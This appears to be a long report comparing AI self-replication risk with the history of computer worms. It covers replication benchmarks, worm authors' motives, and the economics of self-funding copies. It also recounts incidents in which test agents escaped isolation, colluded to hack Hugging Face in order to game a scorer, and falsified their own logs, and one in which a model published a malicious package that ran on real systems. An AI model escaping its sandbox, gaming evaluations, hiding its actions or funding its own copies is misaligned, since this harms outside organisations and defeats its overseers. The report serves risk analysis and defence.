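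A model that scores well on separate tasks may still fail to replicate, because it has to complete every stage. If it had an independent 60 per cent chance of completing each of four stages, it would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time (0.6⁴). The tasks are also simplified and take place in controlled settings. The UK AI Security Institute thought that the models available at the time were unlikely to replicate under real conditions, partly because they would have to remain undetected throughout. It had seen no model try to replicate without being told to.

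Palisade's agents later completed a whole sequence from break-in to working copy, which RepliBench had not tested. But they didn't have to steal weights from a company, pay for servers or hide from anyone. Neither set of results shows how often a model could complete all of these steps in one attempt against real defences.

### If capable models become smaller

Size and hardware would limit replication less if small models became capable enough to replicate, and Palisade's results suggest that this is happening. Qwen3.5-35B never made a working copy, while its successor Qwen3.6-35B, with the same number of parameters, did so in 13 per cent of runs. Qwen3.6-27B, which is smaller than either, succeeded in 33 per cent, the same rate as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 achieved when installing a larger Qwen model.

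*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, Anthropic, October 2026) extends this to household devices. Zhou and Freeman report that a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tested. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole simplified test. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

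That date depends on a trend continuing, and on a test that left out or simplified the hacking. If the date is roughly right, the effect on *N* could be large, because a replicator could run on smart ovens and cheap television boxes instead of servers with expensive GPUs. It would also not depend on a provider or data centre that someone could shut down. Compressed to four bits per parameter, a 9-billion-parameter model takes up 4.5 gigabytes and can be copied in six minutes at 100 megabits per second.

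A model that fits on a television box would still be about 11 million times as large as Slammer, and it would run slowly on a cheap device. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to double in days, whereas Slammer's doubled in seconds. The model would also be weaker than the best data-centre models of its time, which defenders can use. But it wouldn't have to be better than those models to spread among devices that still have their factory-set passwords.

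## Who chooses the damage: human motives and an AI system's own goals

A worm can spread widely and still do little harm. Slammer infected nearly every computer it could reach, but its author gave it no payload. Of the 17 major worms in Halstead and Righetti's dataset, only four damaged data. Deleting files is among the easier things to program, so the people who wrote the other 13 could probably have done far more damage than they did.

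Most malware authors left out destructive code altogether. This may be partly because a worm that wipes a machine at once can no longer spread from it. But a worm can delay the damage, so most authors seem to have had other aims. The mild record of malware therefore depends partly on human motives, and it is a good guide to AI replicators only if they, or the people who release them, have similar aims.

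### What the authors of 17 worms wanted

Halstead and Righetti distinguish an attacker's goals from the side effects of the attack. North Korea apparently released WannaCry to raise money, and the economic harm was a foreseeable side effect. Russia aimed NotPetya at Ukraine and did not foresee the damage to Russian companies. The table sorts the worms by their creators' goals.

| Aim | Clear cases | Possible cases |
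|---|---|---|
| Money | 4 (Mimail, Storm Worm, Conficker, WannaCry) | 2 (SoBig, MyDoom) |
| Damage to chosen targets | 2 (Yaha, NotPetya) | 2 (Code Red, MyDoom) |
| Widespread destruction | 0 | 4 (Melissa, ILOVEYOU, Code Red, Sasser) |
| Showing skill | 0 | 2 (ILOVEYOU, Sasser) |
| Unknown | 5 (Klez, Nimda, SirCam, Slammer, Swen) | |

Four worms appear twice because their creators may have had either of two aims, so the entries add up to 21. Money was clearly the aim in about a quarter of the cases and possibly in another 12 per cent. Widespread destruction may have been the aim in a quarter, but the evidence is thin. Melissa's author said that the damage was an accident. The people who wrote ILOVEYOU and Sasser may simply have wanted to show what they could do. Of the four worms in that row, only ILOVEYOU damaged data.

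Halstead and Righetti think the five worms with unknown motives were probably also meant to cause destruction or show skill, because their creators had no obvious way to make money from them. This is a guess by elimination, and the worms could just as well have been experiments that got out of hand.

Several of the other aims were narrow. A group called the Indian Snakes released Yaha to attack Pakistani websites after Pakistani hackers defaced Indian ones. Mimail attacked organizations that fight spam, and spammers may have paid for it. The criminals behind Storm Worm sold attacks of this kind. Attackers like these need the infected computers to keep working, so they have a reason not to wreck them.

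### Why capable attackers held back

Individual hackers mainly risk prosecution, and some have released worms anyway. Criminal groups have more to lose, because a worm that causes damage in many countries brings diplomatic pressure on the government that shelters them and may also infect computers there. Russia rarely prosecutes cybercriminals, but it arrested members of the DarkSide group after their attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline company, caused a diplomatic incident. Another ransomware group, BlackMatter, avoids certain industries for this reason.

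The main reasons for a government not to release a worm are that the worm may damage that government's own country or its allies, and that the team able to build it could spend its time on espionage instead. Other governments tolerate espionage in practice, but not destructive attacks. Conventional weapons are also often more effective. North Korea has less to fear than most, because it is already under heavy sanctions and has few computers exposed to the internet, but a worm could still hit China, on which it depends.

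Halstead and Righetti surveyed experts and superforecasters on how likely it was that, within a year, at least one attacker of each type would be willing to release a data-damaging worm if able to. The table gives the median answers of the experts and superforecasters, along with Halstead and Righetti's own estimates.

| Attacker | Halstead and Righetti | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
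| Hobbyist hacker | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Professional hacker working alone | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Team of ten experienced hackers | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| State team of about 100 | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| State team of about 1,000 | 3% | 35% | 5% |

The high figures for individuals don't mean that most hackers are destructive. If each of *n* hackers is willing with an independent probability *p*, the chance that at least one is willing is

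1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Halstead and Righetti estimate that there are about a million hobbyists. With that many people, the result reaches 99 per cent when *p* is about 4.6 in a million, so five willing people would be enough.

In Halstead and Righetti's model, the risk from each type of attacker is the chance that they are able to release a destructive worm multiplied by the chance that they are willing to. Since about 2005, the people most willing to release one have mostly lacked the skill, and most people with the skill have had reasons not to. AI that makes strong exploits easy to develop would remove the skill barrier without changing anyone's motives.

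The estimates for teams of ten range from 4 to 90 per cent, which makes them too uncertain to rely on heavily. Halstead and Righetti chose a low figure because some criminal groups were very likely able to release destructive worms between 1998 and 2008, yet none released a worm they expected to cause national or global damage. Terrorists might be less cautious, but no terrorist group has released a major worm.

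### The botnet that nobody used

Conficker is the clearest case of restraint. A Ukrainian criminal group released it in 2008, and it infected about 10 million Windows computers, roughly 17 times as many machines as Mirai had at its peak. Mirai was still large enough to take major websites offline. Conficker's makers wanted money but never used their botnet for a major attack.

To explain why Conficker's operators held back, Halstead and Righetti cite a 2019 article by the journalist Mark Bowden, which says the worm spread much further than its makers intended and attracted so much attention from security specialists that it became "too hot to use". Those specialists were also working to cut the operators off from their botnet, so fear of arrest may not be the whole explanation. Even so, defenders had failed to keep Conficker out of 10 million computers, and how much damage it then did depended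 partly on how much risk a few criminals would take.

An AI system that controlled the same botnet would not have to fear prison. It might still avoid a conspicuous attack, because attention could lead people to find and remove its copies. But that would be a reason to wait, and it would weaken as the system became harder to remove. A botnet left idle by a person and one left idle by an AI system would look alike from the outside, so defenders could not safely take the inactivity as a sign that the controller meant no serious harm.

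### Goals in place of payloads

A payload is a fixed set of actions, so WannaCry could not work around its kill switch once someone had triggered it. A program that pursues a goal chooses the actions it predicts will best achieve that goal, and tries something else when they fail. The Toronto worm did this on a small scale when its copies removed a safety check that was preventing new copies from starting.

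Botnets are more flexible than WannaCry because their operators can send new orders, but a person has to think of those orders. If the program chooses how to pursue a goal, even the person who released it may not know what it will do. Defenders can't find out by reading its code, the way they could with a conventional payload.

A goal can also give a system reasons to acquire things nobody told it to acquire. Suppose someone tells an agent to keep a website online for a year. A spare server would help in case the first one fails, and so would money to rent it and a second copy of the agent to look after it. Money, computing power and continued operation are useful for almost any long task, so many writers on AI risk expect systems with very different goals to seek them. This idea is known as instrumental convergence.

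Some deterrents would remain. As Rohlf noted, the threat of arrest doesn't deter a model, but it still applies to a person who releases one. An AI replicator has no home country to protect from blowback, but it needs working networks and electricity. Opportunity cost could still matter, because using a strong exploit in a conspicuous attack usually means losing it, though this cost would be small for a system that could easily find another.

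### Why a goal might not lead to spreading or harm

Many goals give a system little reason to spread. An agent with a short task may finish it sooner without copying itself, since copying takes time and computing power and may attract attention. Resources are useful for almost any goal, but not in unlimited amounts, and asking the owner for another server is usually easier than stealing one.

A copy may also fail to share the original's goal. In Palisade's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 installed a Qwen model, which might behave quite differently from Claude on an open-ended task. Even a copy with identical weights can act differently if its instructions or notes change. A system pursuing a goal would therefore have some reason to be wary of making copies it couldn't supervise.

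Divergence among copies could also put people at risk. If a replicator made 100,000 copies and each had an independent one-in-50,000 chance of acquiring a destructive aim, the chance that at least one would do so is about 86 per cent, by the same formula as for hackers. But independence is doubtful, because copies of one model share most of their tendencies. A single stray copy would also have to act alone, and the others might work against it.

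The strongest reason for reassurance is that very few goals require mass destruction. Any AI system of the near future will depend on people to make its chips and supply its electricity, so a general collapse would probably end it too. This reason would weaken if machines could maintain themselves, or if a system treated people as the main obstacle to its goal. It also doesn't apply to a person who wants destruction and gives a replicator that aim. The survey answers suggest that a small number of such people exist, and an AI replicator could supply the skill they lack.

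### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents caused serious trouble while pursuing an aim that nobody had given them. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym, with some safeguards turned off, to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. Some found a way to exchange messages through an internal software store and to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models.

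Two members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

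The agents attacked Hugging Face for a surprisingly petty reason, which was mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve in the required way, so they looked for ways to cheat. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the secret codes that counted as answers. But they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject any code obtained by cheating. OpenAI was not using a scorer of that kind, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the codes they already had.

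According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognized in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined in because they thought it would help the shared effort to cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Some gave up their own chance of passing to collect information for the rest.

Someone had to decide that WannaCry would encrypt files, but nobody at OpenAI decided that its agents should attack another company. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents' actions as an unintended result of their attempts to solve the test. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. The behaviour had first appeared in May. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considered the breach as much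 a failure of alignment (matching the models' aims to their developers' intentions) as of security.

The incident also gives some support to the view that most goals give an AI system no reason to destroy things. The agents gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded private code, but destroying those systems would not have helped them pass a test. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own report, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautious, according to Fortune (2026). Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done worse if it had served their purpose. They also had to use an OpenAI model to read most of the records, and they warn that its summaries may have been too favorable to the agents.

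OpenAI had started the agents, and they recruited others that were already running instead of copying themselves, so this was not self-replication. The attack slowed early on 12 July, when many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same time. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. The agents spread a plan through messages, which makes the incident more like a self-copying prompt than a worm. Malware has never spread by giving other programs reasons to join in.

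OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and expects many other models, including open-source ones, to soon become as capable. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, also sees it as a major warning. The incident is good evidence that a group of agents can develop and pursue a harmful plan over several days, but it doesn't show that they would try to keep themselves running after the test.

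### A malicious package on 15 systems

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its models broke into the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access.

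In one case, Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company and find a hidden piece of information. It found instructions for the company's developers to install a software package that did not exist. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name in PyPI, a public registry of Python software, so that the company's computers would install it.

To do this, the model needed an account, which required an email address, and the email provider asked for a phone number. The model couldn't find a free number, so it tried several ways to get money to buy one. These all failed, but it eventually found an email provider that didn't require a number. This is a small, real example of a system seeking money as a means to its goal without being told to.

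The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The package stole the company's credentials, and the model used them to get further into its systems.

Early on, the model reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet connection was real. It then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026. Anthropic says it found no evidence that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own, and thinks the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, and it was still discussing an outside review with METR when it published. But the conclusion is consistent with the facts Anthropic reported, since the model was trying to complete its assigned task and wrongly believed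 it was in a simulation.

The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, continued, while the newest, an internal research model, stopped. Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better.

Like Shai-Hulud, the package used a software registry to reach other people's computers, but it was not a worm. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the 15 systems passed it on, and the package did not contain the model. PyPI's security systems removed it automatically. Anthropic also says that none of its models copied itself out of the company's systems.

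In both incidents, a false belief, about a scorer in one case and a simulation in the other, led to real harm. Someone making the malware argument can point out that most worm writers did not want general ruin, but a system that misunderstands its situation can do damage without any such wish. So far, the damage has been limited because the assigned tasks required so little.

### From infected computers to civilizational harm

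ILOVEYOU and Conficker infected many computers without causing civilizational harm. To cause such harm, a replicator, or a person directing it, would have to use the computers it infected for something much worse than anything malware has done. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists the main possibilities researchers discuss: a cyberattack that cripples infrastructure, help with biological or chemical weapons, and a concentration of power that brings down civilization.

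| Route | What would have to happen after infection | Closest case in malware | What malware never attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled infrastructure | Damage to power, water and other basic services in most countries, faster than people can repair it | NotPetya in Ukraine; Stuxnet at one site | Lasting physical damage at many sites at once |
| Help with weapons | Expert guidance reaches people who have the materials and the will to use it | None | Any part of this |
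| Gradual gain of influence | The system acquires money, allies and control over important decisions, and nobody stops it | Botnets that earn money for their operators | Gaining money or power for the program's own ends |

The malware record is most informative about infrastructure. The Stuxnet operation suggests that an attacker would have to prepare separately for each type of plant. An AI system could reduce the work by having many copies study different plants at once, but it might still need physical equipment to test an attack. It would also have to keep services down while engineers restored backups and replaced broken parts. These obstacles don't depend on whether the attacker is human. The record can't show how often a determined attempt would succeed, because as far as Halstead and Righetti know, no state has tried to cause broad destruction around the world with a worm.

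The number of infected computers matters much less if the goal is to build a weapon. Stolen machines could provide money, computing power and a place to hide, but the danger would depend on the model's expertise and on whether it could find people with a laboratory. One capable copy might be enough. The small models that could spread across television boxes are probably the least suited to this. No worm has ever been able to give expert advice, so the history of malware provides no evidence for or against this risk.

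Gradually gaining influence is the most speculative of the three. An AI system might earn money, hire people who don't know what they are working for, or offer its services to a government under sanctions. It might also get into an AI company's systems and interfere with the training of the next model. At first, it would have far less money and computing power than the large AI companies, and people who noticed it would try to stop it. Malware has never faced these problems, because people collected the money it made and decided how to use it.

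Axios reports that the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* judged current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. Axios says they would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. The report came out before the break-in at Hugging Face, where some agents learned to falsify the records of their own commands. Wijk and colleagues found such falsification in about 7 per cent of the records they examined, though only as small and obvious tests. The agents kept their joint effort going for about four days, whereas gradually gaining influence would probably take months or years.

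## How malware earns money and whether AI copies could pay for themselves

Worms spread at the same rate whether or not their makers earned money, because they ran on their victims' hardware. An AI replicator that rents its hardware would have to earn enough to cover the rent. It could spend any surplus on more copies, which no known worm has done.

### How infected computers earn money

Criminals make money from infected computers by sending spam that advertises goods and by committing fraud, such as stealing bank passwords or making the computers click on adverts that pay per click. They also encrypt files and demand a ransom, and install hidden programs that mine cryptocurrency, using the victim's processor and electricity for calculations that earn new coins.

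It is hard to find out how much malware earns because criminals don't disclose their income. Joshua Corman of IBM claimed that spam from the Storm botnet alone was making "millions and millions of dollars every day". Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues tested such claims in *Spamalytics* (2008) by infiltrating the botnet.

Storm's operators ran a few master servers, which sent spam jobs to infected computers through other infected computers called proxies. The researchers set up eight proxies and changed the web links in the jobs passing through them, so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised site. They counted a sale when a visitor reached the purchase page, and they took no money or card details. They also changed the links in spam meant to infect new machines, replacing the malware with a harmless program, and counted how many people ran it.

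| | Pharmacy spam | Spam that spread Storm |
|---|---|---|
| Emails workers tried to send | 347.6 million | 123.8 million |
| Accepted by mail servers (estimate) | 82.7 million | 31.2 million |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 6,548 |
| Sales or infections | 28 | 541 |
| Emails per sale or infection | 12.4 million | 229,000 |

The 28 sales would have brought in $2,731.88 over 26 days. The team's proxies handled only about 1.5 per cent of the botnet, so Kanich and colleagues estimate that the whole pharmacy campaign brought in about $7,000 a day, and would have brought in $3.5 million a year if it had never paused. That is substantial revenue, but far less than millions of dollars a day. They warn against applying their rates to other spam, and with only 28 sales, the estimate could be off by a third or more through chance alone.

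The business worked only because the computers were free. Spam senders for hire charged just under $80 per million emails, so hiring one to send the pharmacy spam would have cost more than $25,000, about ten times what the spam earned. Kanich and colleagues therefore suspect that Storm's operators were advertising the drugs themselves. On average, 23 workers were connected to each of the team's proxies, so an infected computer earned roughly two or three cents an hour, too little to cover the cost of renting one.

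Storm's operators could also expand the botnet cheaply. By the figures in the table, the emails needed to infect one new machine would have earned about $1.80 if they had advertised drugs instead. But the operators had to decide how much spam to use for each purpose, and income from the pharmacy led to new infections only if they chose to spend time or money on spreading Storm.

Ransom now brings in far more. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial crime unit, received reports of more than $2.1 billion in ransomware payments from 2022 to 2024, with a peak of about $1.1 billion in 2023. For 2025, the research company Chainalysis traced about $820 million in cryptocurrency and expects the figure to reach $900 million as it identifies more payments. Payments were probably about level with 2024, when the first count was $813 million and later grew to $892 million, although The Record's *Ransomware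 payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* presents the 2025 figure as a fall. Claimed attacks rose by half, but only 28 per cent of victims paid, the lowest share on record.

Typical ransoms are smaller than some averages suggest. Rohlf's essay on AI replication gives an average ransom of about $5 million for 2024, but FinCEN's totals work out to about $500,000 per incident over three years. According to The Record, Chainalysis found a median payment of $12,738 in 2024 and $59,565 in 2025. An AI system using ransomware could not count on a single attack to fund it for years.

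These sums went to people, and gangs spent some of the money on new attacks. Chainalysis traced $14 million in 2025 to initial access brokers, hackers who break into companies and sell the access. That is less than 2 per cent of the ransoms it traced. Gangs have other costs too, but they can also keep the profit or retire, so even very profitable malware did not grow in proportion to its income.

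### What a replicator could buy

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines AI systems that earn money and use it to keep themselves running and start new copies. Such a system has no legal identity, so it would struggle to open a bank account. It could hold cryptocurrency instead, because controlling a cryptocurrency wallet requires only its secret key. Some companies that sell access to language models or rent out servers already accept cryptocurrency.

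A replicator with money could rent computers instead of breaking into them. Its spread would then be limited by its income and the supply of suitable hardware for rent, rather than by the number of vulnerable computers (*N* in the standard model of worm outbreaks). Even if a company patched every flaw in its own network, the replicator could still run on servers rented elsewhere.

A self-replicating AI could also buy access to other people's systems. The Record reports that the average price of access to a victim's network fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, and SANS Institute, a security training organization, gives $671 for 2025. Prices are low partly because much of the access brokers sell has limited use, and most office networks don't have the GPUs that a large model needs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* describes other services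 that criminals and state-linked hackers already share, such as hosting companies that tolerate crime and networks that route traffic through home internet connections. An AI system with cryptocurrency could presumably buy these services too.

An elite exploit would be much harder to afford. Brokers pay at least $1 million for one, so a thousand copies that each made a profit of 50 cents an hour would have to save for 83 days. They would also need to find a seller willing to deal with them.

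Finally, a replicator could pay people to do what it couldn't do itself, such as pass an identity check or plug in a computer. Some people might help without pay. *Personality Self-Replicators* mentions money, persuasion and misguided ideology as possible reasons people might help.

A replicator becomes persistent when it can start new copies faster than people remove the old ones. Earning enough to cover its costs would not make it hard to stop. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent with plenty of money still stops working if its only host shuts it down.

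### When a population of paying copies grows

A simple formula combines income and removal. Suppose that each copy earns *e* dollars an hour and costs *c* dollars an hour to run. Starting another copy costs *K*, which includes the first payment for a server, setting up accounts and any failed attempts. If the copies spend their whole surplus on new copies, each one pays for (*e* − *c*)/*K* new copies per hour. People remove copies at a rate *d* per hour. The population then grows at the rate

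*g* = (*e* − *c*)/*K* − *d*.

If *g* is positive, the number of copies doubles every ln 2/*g* hours. If it is negative, the population shrinks.

If a copy earns $2.50 an hour, costs $2 an hour to run and needs $500 to start another, the growth rate *g* with no removal is 0.50/500, or 0.001 per hour. The population then doubles in 693 hours, about 29 days. If copies last 20 days (480 hours) on average, the removal rate *d* is 1/480, about 0.0021 per hour. Copies are then removed faster than they are replaced, and the population halves about every 27 days. On stolen hardware, the running cost *c* is zero and the first term rises to 0.005, so the population grows even at the same removal rate.

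| Hardware | Surplus per hour | Mean life | New copies each copy pays for | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented | $0.50 | No removal | No limit | Doubles in about 29 days |
| Rented | $0.50 | 20 days | 0.48 | Halves in about 27 days |
| Stolen | $2.50 | 20 days | 2.4 | Doubles in about 10 days |

The fourth column corresponds to a worm's reproduction number *R*, so the population grows only if each copy more than pays for its replacement before someone removes it. On rented computing power, a copy takes 1,000 hours, or about 42 days, to earn the price of one replacement. If copies last 20 days on average, each would have to earn $3.04 an hour on rented computing power to keep the population steady, or $1.04 an hour on stolen computing power.

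All these values are invented, and the result depends heavily on the start-up cost. An agent that consists of a few text files needs no GPU of its own, and *Personality Self-Replicators* lists several hosting services with free tiers. If starting a copy cost $5 instead of $500, a surplus of 50 cents an hour and a mean life of 20 days would give a doubling time of about seven hours. The companies whose models the agents used would soon notice growth that fast.

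The calculation for copies on hijacked computers is probably too favourable to the replicator. Breaking in has its own costs, especially as few machines can run a large model, and an owner who notices a slow computer or a high electricity bill may clean it sooner than a cloud company would close a paid account. With the other numbers unchanged, these copies would need to last just over eight days on average. Like worms, they would also be limited by the supply of vulnerable machines.

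The formula also assumes that the copies pool their money. If each kept a separate wallet and lost its savings when someone removed it, only about one rented copy in eight would survive long enough to save $500. A copy would then pay for 0.14 new ones on average instead of 0.48. Pooling solves this, but someone could empty the shared wallet, and Qu and colleagues give the example of a developer who withdraws the funds. They expect the first self-funding agents to share a wallet with their developer or to pay the developer part of their surplus, because people have more reason to build agents that make them money. As with botnets, some of the income from these early replicators would therefore go to a person instead of into growth.

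AI copies could react to a shortage of money, which worms never had to do. Rohlf notes that an AI agent would know exactly how long its funds would last. It could switch to slower or less accurate computation to make them last longer. That might keep it running through a week of low income, but would probably also reduce its earnings.

### What AI agents have earned so far

There is little direct evidence on whether an AI agent can earn more than it costs. The best test of paid work is the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which has 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. A human professional had already completed each project for a fee. An AI agent receives the same instructions and files, and human judges decide whether a paying client would find its work at least as good as the professional's.

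The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects in October 2025. Less than eight months later, Anthropic's Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 on 6.3 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (The Decoder gives 16.1 per cent for Fable 5.) The newer agents also had better software around them, including a second agent that criticized the first one's work, which may explain part of the increase.

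The test gives enough information for a rough estimate of profit. The Decoder puts the combined value of the projects at $144,000, an average of $600 each. If clients paid the full human price for acceptable work and nothing for the rest, and the models were equally likely to succeed on cheap and expensive projects, Fable 5 would earn about $95 per project attempted and Opus 4.8 about $50. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project and Opus 4.8 up to $50.

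| Model | Projects done acceptably | Expected income per attempt | Spending limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $50 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95 | $150 |

On these numbers, an agent that spent its whole budget every time would at best break even. Most attempts probably cost less than the limit, since the testers set it high enough that agents would rarely reach it. An agent could also do better by accepting only work it was good at. However, the test leaves out finding clients, paying a freelancing site's commission and dealing with clients who received the 84 per cent of Fable 5's work that wasn't good enough. The agents also tended to overrate their work, which would make it harder for them to choose the right jobs.

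Qu and colleagues complain that few tests measure income and costs together. *EcoGym* (2026) measures both in a simulated freelance market, subtracting the agent's expenses from its revenue. The agent fails if it runs out of money. (It also fails if it runs out of energy or suffers burnout, limits that don't apply to real AI agents.) However, the money isn't real, and an AI model judges the work. That model agreed with human judges 87 per cent of the time, but automated judges can be much less accurate on newer systems. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge on the *Remote Labor Index*, it passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as human judges did. An agent's simulated income could therefore be much higher than what real clients would pay.

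Some agents have reportedly earned money. Qu and colleagues cite an account by a developer named Benavides of an agent that wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about ten cents a post and $1.19 an hour. They don't give its running costs. At one dollar an hour, a rate that MiniMax reports for one of its cheaper models, the agent would have cleared 19 cents an hour and needed nearly 16 weeks to save $500. One week's income is also weak evidence of what an agent would earn after the platform changed its rules or many other agents started publishing similar posts.

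People have tried to get AI agents, such as those run with OpenClaw, to fund themselves through prediction markets, gig work, job applications and new cryptocurrency tokens. *Personality Self-Replicators* reports that many of these attempts failed and some succeeded, but warns that hype and reality are very difficult to tell apart, because one way to profit from OpenClaw is to sell guides to making money with it. Income from a new token is also ambiguous, as it may come from buyers who hope the price will rise rather than from anyone who wanted the agent's work.

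Automaton is the best-known project of this kind in the post. Its creator wants to release self-replicating agents, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, tried and failed to talk him out of it. The project is good evidence that someone will deliberately try to release such agents, but not that the agents can earn enough to cover their costs. The post is even more sceptical of Moltbunker, which advertises a network where agents could run and copy themselves outside any company's control, and describes it as probably a cryptocurrency scam.

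Claude Mythos 5 failed to find the money for a phone number, which suggests that an agent can be skilled enough to break into a company and still be unable to raise a small sum.

Qu and colleagues call self-funding agents a near-term possibility because most of the parts already exist, but they acknowledge that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long periods. Small errors build up over long tasks, and agents that change their own instructions sometimes get worse at things they could already do. These problems are less serious for a single project than for a business that has to run for months. However, the *Remote Labor Index* results suggest that agents' ability to earn money is improving quickly, and a twofold change in either earnings or costs could turn a loss into a surplus.

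### Competition from other AI

An agent's earnings also depend on who else is selling the same work. *The Agentic Clusterfuck*, an online post, describes a scenario in which an open-weight agent, told to earn as much as possible, can cover its computing costs and make a modest profit. If that profit beat other investments, people would have a strong incentive to start huge numbers of agents, and agents without legal or ethical limits might earn the most. The author estimates about a 35 per cent chance that something like this will happen in the next few years.

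The main economic objection, made in a reader's reply to *The Agentic Clusterfuck*, is that independent agents would have to compete with AI run by companies that already have customers and get computing power, storage and electricity more cheaply. Such a company could add another AI worker for less than an independent agent spends to keep running. The reader thinks crime wouldn't solve this problem, because cartels and hostile intelligence agencies could run their own AI with some of the same advantages.

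Companies also have legal advantages, since they can sign contracts, use banks and call the police when someone steals from them. A rogue copy would find it hard to catch up by improving its own model, because training a model takes much more computing power than running one. Rohlf thinks legitimate online work could pay for an agent to keep running and make copies but probably not to train a new model, though he thinks large ransoms might. The owners of the hardware that runs the best models also have good reason to guard it closely.

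One proponent of this argument forecast in August 2026 that rogue agents would never control more than 1 per cent of the world's inference compute, the computing power used to run AI models after training. The forecast assumes that AI companies invest in their own security and that governments do not prevent them from using their best models to defend other systems. Even 1 per cent could be a lot. If the world ran its AI on the equivalent of, hypothetically, ten million high-end GPUs, 1 per cent would be enough to run 100,000 copies of a model that fits on one GPU.

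However, rogue copies may not pay for their computing power. Bulk discounts don't help a business undercut copies that run for free on hijacked machines or on stolen accounts with an AI company. Suppose competition halves a copy's earnings, from $2.50 to $1.25 an hour. A copy on rented computers would then lose 75 cents an hour and soon run out of money. By the growth formula, copies on stolen computing power with a mean life of 20 days would still double in number about every 69 days.

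But computing power becomes harder to steal as it becomes more valuable, because owners who can easily sell time on a GPU have more reason to notice that someone else is using it. The machines that nobody watches are mostly old or weak, and the models that fit on them may not earn $1.25 an hour. Those models don't need to do professional work, though, since the Storm botnet's infected computers were worthwhile at two or three cents an hour.

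The competition argument is also weak on crime, because legitimate companies may take most of the honest work but won't compete to run scams or demand ransoms. If rogue copies collected every ransom that Chainalysis expects to find for 2025, about $900 million, they could keep some 51,000 copies running for a year at $2 an hour. If each copy lasted only 20 days and cost $500 to replace, the same money would support about 34,000. Conficker infected far more computers, ten million, but it couldn't plan as the AI copies could.

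Besides running ransomware, criminals steal cryptocurrency. Rohlf cites estimates that North Korea alone stole between $600 million and $1 billion of it in 2022. AI could also make some crimes profitable that now take too much work, such as long personal scams against people with little money. But human criminals can use the same models and already have ways to launder the proceeds. Rogue copies would have to take business from them or find victims they had overlooked.

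Some copies might not have to make a profit. *The Agentic Clusterfuck* points out that a government or terrorist group could fund agents to carry out hacking or disinformation, and let them earn what they can to reduce the cost. A subsidy of 54 cents an hour per copy would be enough to keep the rented copies in the earlier example from dying out. For a thousand copies, that is about $13,000 a day.

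## Detection, takedown and clean-up

A replicator that covers its costs can still fail if people find its copies and remove them. Defenders fighting a botnet try to find the infected machines, cut them off from the operator, and then clean and patch them one by one. They have sometimes cut the machines off within months, but cleaning takes much longer because the machines have millions of owners, many of whom never learn of the infection.

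The main tool for cutting infected machines off from their operator is a sinkhole. The machines contact the operator for orders, usually at a web address that the malware contains or generates. If defenders seize that address, or register it first, the machines contact the defenders' server instead. This server is the sinkhole, and it sends no orders but logs every machine that connects. This disables the botnet and gives defenders a list of victims, but it doesn't remove the malware from the machines.

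### Conficker

Microsoft released a patch for the flaw Conficker used about four weeks before the worm appeared in November 2008. The following January, one security firm estimated that 30 per cent of Windows computers still didn't have the patch. Each infected machine used a formula to generate 250 web addresses a day and tried them for instructions. Defenders had to block all 250, because the worm's author needed to register only one to send instructions.

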